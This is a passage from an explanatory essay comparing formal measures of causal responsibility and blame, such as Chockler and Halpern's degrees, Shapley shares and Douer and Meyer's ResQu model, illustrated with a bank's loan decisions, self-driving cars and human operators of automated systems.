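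Chockler and Halpern suggest weights for cases where the size of each person's contribution matters. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch, another dumps 100, and either load alone would break it. Without weights, each person's degree of responsibility is 1/2. With weights, it is their own load divided by the sum of that load and the load that would have to be removed to make theirs decisive, which gives 0.9 for the first person and 0.1 for the second.

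### The choice of causal model

Every such figure depends on a causal model, which lists the relevant facts and the rules for how they depend on one another. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from the philosophy literature, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is perfect, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy's had not.

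| Causal model | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|
| Records only who threw | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Also records whose rock hit | 1 | 0 |
| The same, but rules out scenarios in which an accurate throw misses | 1/2 | 0 |

Suzy's responsibility is 1 in the second model because the analyst may hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit. In that case, the bottle would have survived if Suzy had not thrown. The third model excludes this scenario as unreasonable because Billy never misses.

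A bank would face the same choice if its first model refused an application and a second model, which would also have refused it, never ran. The first model's supplier would prefer the version that gives 1/2. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) reviews a refinement that accounts for how normal each scenario is. This fits the way people talk about causes, but somebody still has to decide what is normal.

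### Responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately, because it depends on what a person believed before acting. Their degree of blame is the degree of responsibility the person could have expected:

blame = sum, over the situations the person thought possible, of probability × degree of responsibility.

In one example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and the others hold blanks, but none of the marksmen knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But if each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to be the live one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

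Suppose the clerk on the loan panel votes to refuse before seeing the models' votes, and thinks the probability is 0.5 that both models will refuse, 0.3 that they will split and 0.2 that both will approve. The clerk's degree of responsibility would be 1/2 in the first case, 1 in the second and 0 in the third, because the bank would then make the loan anyway. The clerk's degree of blame for the refusal is therefore 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.55.

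The result depends on which beliefs the analyst uses. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, the degree of blame is 0. But if the medical literature documents the danger well, a lawyer could argue that the calculation should use what the doctor *ought* to have known, which makes the degree high. Similarly, the bank's data team may have had no suspicion about the credit file but still had a duty to check it. The formula can't determine whether it had that duty.

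Neither number measures moral blame, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the person. They also point out that courts may divide responsibility differently. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, each person's degree of responsibility is 1/2, but under a standard American principle the owner could recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy had no money.

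### Dividing responsibility among several agents

Some analysts want the agents' shares of responsibility to add up to the total. The Shapley value, which SHAP uses to divide a score among inputs, can also divide responsibility for an outcome among agents. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies it to two self-driving cars that approach a junction in snow. Neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. They would have crashed only if both had failed to stop.

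The method calculates how likely the crash would have been if some cars had acted as they did while the others had acted in the way most likely to prevent it.

| Cars that keep to not braking | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Each car's share is the average of how much its choice adds to the risk when the other car brakes and when it doesn't. For the first car, this is the mean of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.64. For the second, it is the mean of 0.2 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.6, or 0.24. The first car's share is larger because it was better able to stop. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that the cars could not have avoided.

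The same method gives different answers from Chockler and Halpern's for the votes.

| Vote | Chockler and Halpern | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Election, 11–0 | 1/6 each | 1/11 each |
| Election, 6–5 | 1 for each of the six | 1/6 for each of the six |
| Loan refused 3–0 | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| Loan refused 2–1 | 1 for each refuser | 1/2 for each refuser |

The Shapley value suits a bank that wants to divide a compensation bill, while Chockler and Halpern's measure is better for finding out whose vote could have prevented the applicant's rejection.

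*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows that shares of blame that add up to the total can create bad incentives. The paper studies agents who work towards a common goal, and divides among them the blame for falling short of the best possible result. In an invented example of the problem, a bank's model can pass doubtful applications to a clerk or decide them itself. If the model passes them on, the bank gains 10 points if the clerk checks them and nothing otherwise, and this clerk never checks. If the model decides alone, the bank gains 2 points.

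| What the model does | Result | Shortfall | Blame by what each could have fixed alone | Blame by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes applications on | 0 | 10 | Model 2, clerk 10 | Model 1, clerk 9 |
| Decides alone | 2 | 8 | Model 0, clerk 0 | Model 4, clerk 4 |

When the model decides alone, the result improves from 0 to 2, but the model's Shapley blame rises from 1 to 4 because it has given up the option that would have worked with a diligent clerk. Training the model to avoid this blame would therefore train it to do worse. Blaming each agent for what it could have fixed alone removes that incentive, but it assigns 12 points of blame for a shortfall of 10 in the first row. It assigns none in the second, where both agents would have had to change to improve the result.

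Triantafyllou and colleagues find that another well-known method, the Banzhaf index, can also assign too much blame. They propose a method that doesn't increase an agent's blame for performing better, but it leaves some of the shortfall unexplained. They also want no agent to get more blame merely because the investigator doesn't know exactly how the agents behaved.

A strict yes-or-no test can leave nobody responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) illustrates this *responsibility gap* with two factories that each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, enough for either to exceed the limit alone. If a factory is responsible only when it could have prevented the harm whatever the other did, neither is ever responsible, even when both release the pollutant. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give each factory a responsibility of 1/2 when both release it.

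### AI agents that delegate tasks

These calculations require a record of who did what, and AI agents often leave an incomplete one. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent delegates a task to a second, which uses another company's software to request data from an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records the second agent's request, but not that the first agent started the task. An investigator could then blame the second agent for carrying out a task that the first agent assigned.

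The paper proposes two measures of such records. *Attribution completeness* is the fraction of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain, and *attribution chain depth* is the average number of links recovered. If investigators can trace 60 of 100 actions back to the person who gave the original instruction, completeness is 0.6. Both measure the quality of the evidence, not how responsibility should be divided.

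*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a "responsibility tensor", a table with a number from 0 to 1 for each combination of party, harm and dimension of responsibility. Whoever fills in the table also chooses how much each dimension counts, and the paper recommends recording those weights. Without full *provenance*, a record of where each action came from, the table can still identify the parties. But a figure such as 0.35 would have no causal basis, so it would be more honest to list only the parties' names.

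### A person who works with an automated system

Chockler and Halpern's measure applies to one known sequence of events. Designers may want to know in advance how much a person will contribute, on average, over many uncertain decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, built a measure for this from information theory. If Y is the system's recommendation and X is the person's decision, the person's responsibility is

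H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X).

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Entropy is the sum, with its sign reversed, of each result's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the recommendation is known, and H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two together.

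Suppose a model recommends that a bank approve 50 of 100 loans and refuse the rest, and a loan officer overrules 5 recommendations of each kind. Half of the recommendations and half of the officer's decisions are approvals, so H(X) and H(Y) are both 1. The four combinations of recommendation and decision have probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, so H(X, Y) is 1.47. The officer's responsibility is (1.47 − 1) / 1, or 47%.

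| What the officer does | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0% |
| Overrules 1 of each 50 | 14% |
| Overrules 5 of each 50 | 47% |
| Ignores the model and tosses a coin | 100% |

The last row shows that the number measures independence from the system, not the quality of the person's judgement. The first row is also ambiguous, because an officer who studied every file and happened to agree with the model each time would score 0%, the same as one who never opened a file.

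Douer and Meyer used the measure to calculate the responsibility of an operator who has the final say over an automated weapon's targets. They compared the operator and the system by *sensitivity*, how well each can tell targets from other objects. When the system was more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's responsibility fell below 20%. It rose if the operator and the designers disagreed strongly about which errors were worse, because the operator then had reason to rely less on the system. These figures assume that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the system is, and that conditions do not change over time.

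### Comparing the measure with people's behaviour

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether real people behave this way by asking 60 students to act as quality inspectors. The students judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a system showed a red or green light. The researchers varied how accurate the students and the system could be.

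| Student | System | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

The large error is in the second row. These students trusted themselves too much and would have done better by following the light. A second experiment, with 30 students, found nearly the same gap (12% predicted, 43% measured). It also tested an accurate system that raised many false alarms to miss fewer defects. The students relied on it much less, as predicted (73% predicted, 85% measured).

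Across the six conditions in the two experiments, predicted and measured responsibility had a correlation of 0.98. Measured responsibility also correlated with the students' own ratings of their contribution, at 0.94. Each correlation compares only six pairs of averages, and it can be high even if the model predicts 12% where the true value is 46%. The model is therefore better at ranking designs by how much responsibility they leave to the person than at estimating the exact amount.

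People may judge responsibility differently when they watch a task than when they do it. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), 30 students did the same task while 30 others observed. On a scale from 1 to 7, those doing the task rated their responsibility at 4.5 with the poor system and 2.5 with the good one. The observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1, so the system's quality affected their ratings less. Douer and Meyer also mention a factory control room whose managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the model justified. Evidence from real workplaces is still limited. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) calls its application of the model a proof of concept and leaves more complex automation to future work.

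In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated the responsibility of a driver, a partly automated car and its manufacturer from 0 to 100. They mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran studies with 628 people and found that participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, human or machine.

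People can make such judgements without being mistaken about causes. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* notes that they may also consider an actor's authority, duties and chances to prevent the error. A driver may still have had a duty to pay attention even if a measure of causal contribution shows that they had little influence.

### The person who decides only on paper

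The measures disagree most about someone who formally makes a decision but hardly affects it. Suppose a loan officer is allowed to overrule the model but sees only its score and always follows it. The officer believes that 5% of applicants with a particular score would repay, and refuses an applicant with that score because of it.

| Measure | Officer's result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's responsibility | 1 | The bank would have lent if the officer had approved the loan |
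| Chockler and Halpern's blame | 0.05 | The officer saw a 5% chance of refusing a good borrower |
| Douer and Meyer's responsibility | 0 | The recommendation fully predicts the officer's decisions |

If the software sent the refusal whichever button the officer pressed, the first number would also be 0.

A bank that reported only the first number could make the officer a scapegoat. Douer and Meyer use the term "moral crumple zones" for people who take moral and legal responsibility when a system fails, as a car's crumple zone takes the impact. They conclude that keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee meaningful control. This conclusion matters for legal rules that treat a decision differently when a person takes part in it.

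But the 0 does not mean the officer is blameless either. Officers get a 0 whether they lacked the time or information to check the score or had both and didn't bother. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to know what the officer's job required and allowed.

Organisations can at least define such duties in advance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how providers of general-purpose AI models should assign the duties of overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. An organisation chart that includes these duties shows who should have acted, but not whether that person could have changed the outcome.

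Fault may also depend on what an agent was trying to do, which the causal measures omit. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes an "intention quotient" for examining whether the behaviour of an autonomous system that has caused harm was intentional.

### Whether the measures need an explanation

None of these calculations requires anyone to understand how a model works internally. The bank needs the three votes and the majority rule for the loan panel, and it needs to rerun the model with a debt of £2,500 for the wrong credit file. It needs only a record of recommendations and decisions to calculate the officer's responsibility on Douer and Meyer's measure. Triantafyllou and colleagues likewise treat explainability and the attribution of blame as separate parts of accountability.

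The first two calculations need to establish what would have happened otherwise, which is also what a counterfactual explanation gives. If such a statement counts as an explanation, these measures arguably require one, but it must cover the whole process, including who could overrule whom. Even a perfect account of the model alone would leave that out.

Resolving a dispute about the model's parts requires an explanation of the model. Nobody could calculate a degree of responsibility for the hidden 8-point penalty without first discovering it. Explanations can also change how much blame a person deserves. Suppose the officer's screen had shown that the refusal depended on a £7,500 loan that the applicant said was paid off, and the officer had then estimated a 40% chance of refusing a good borrower. The officer's degree of responsibility would still be 1, but the degree of blame would rise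 from 0.05 to 0.4.
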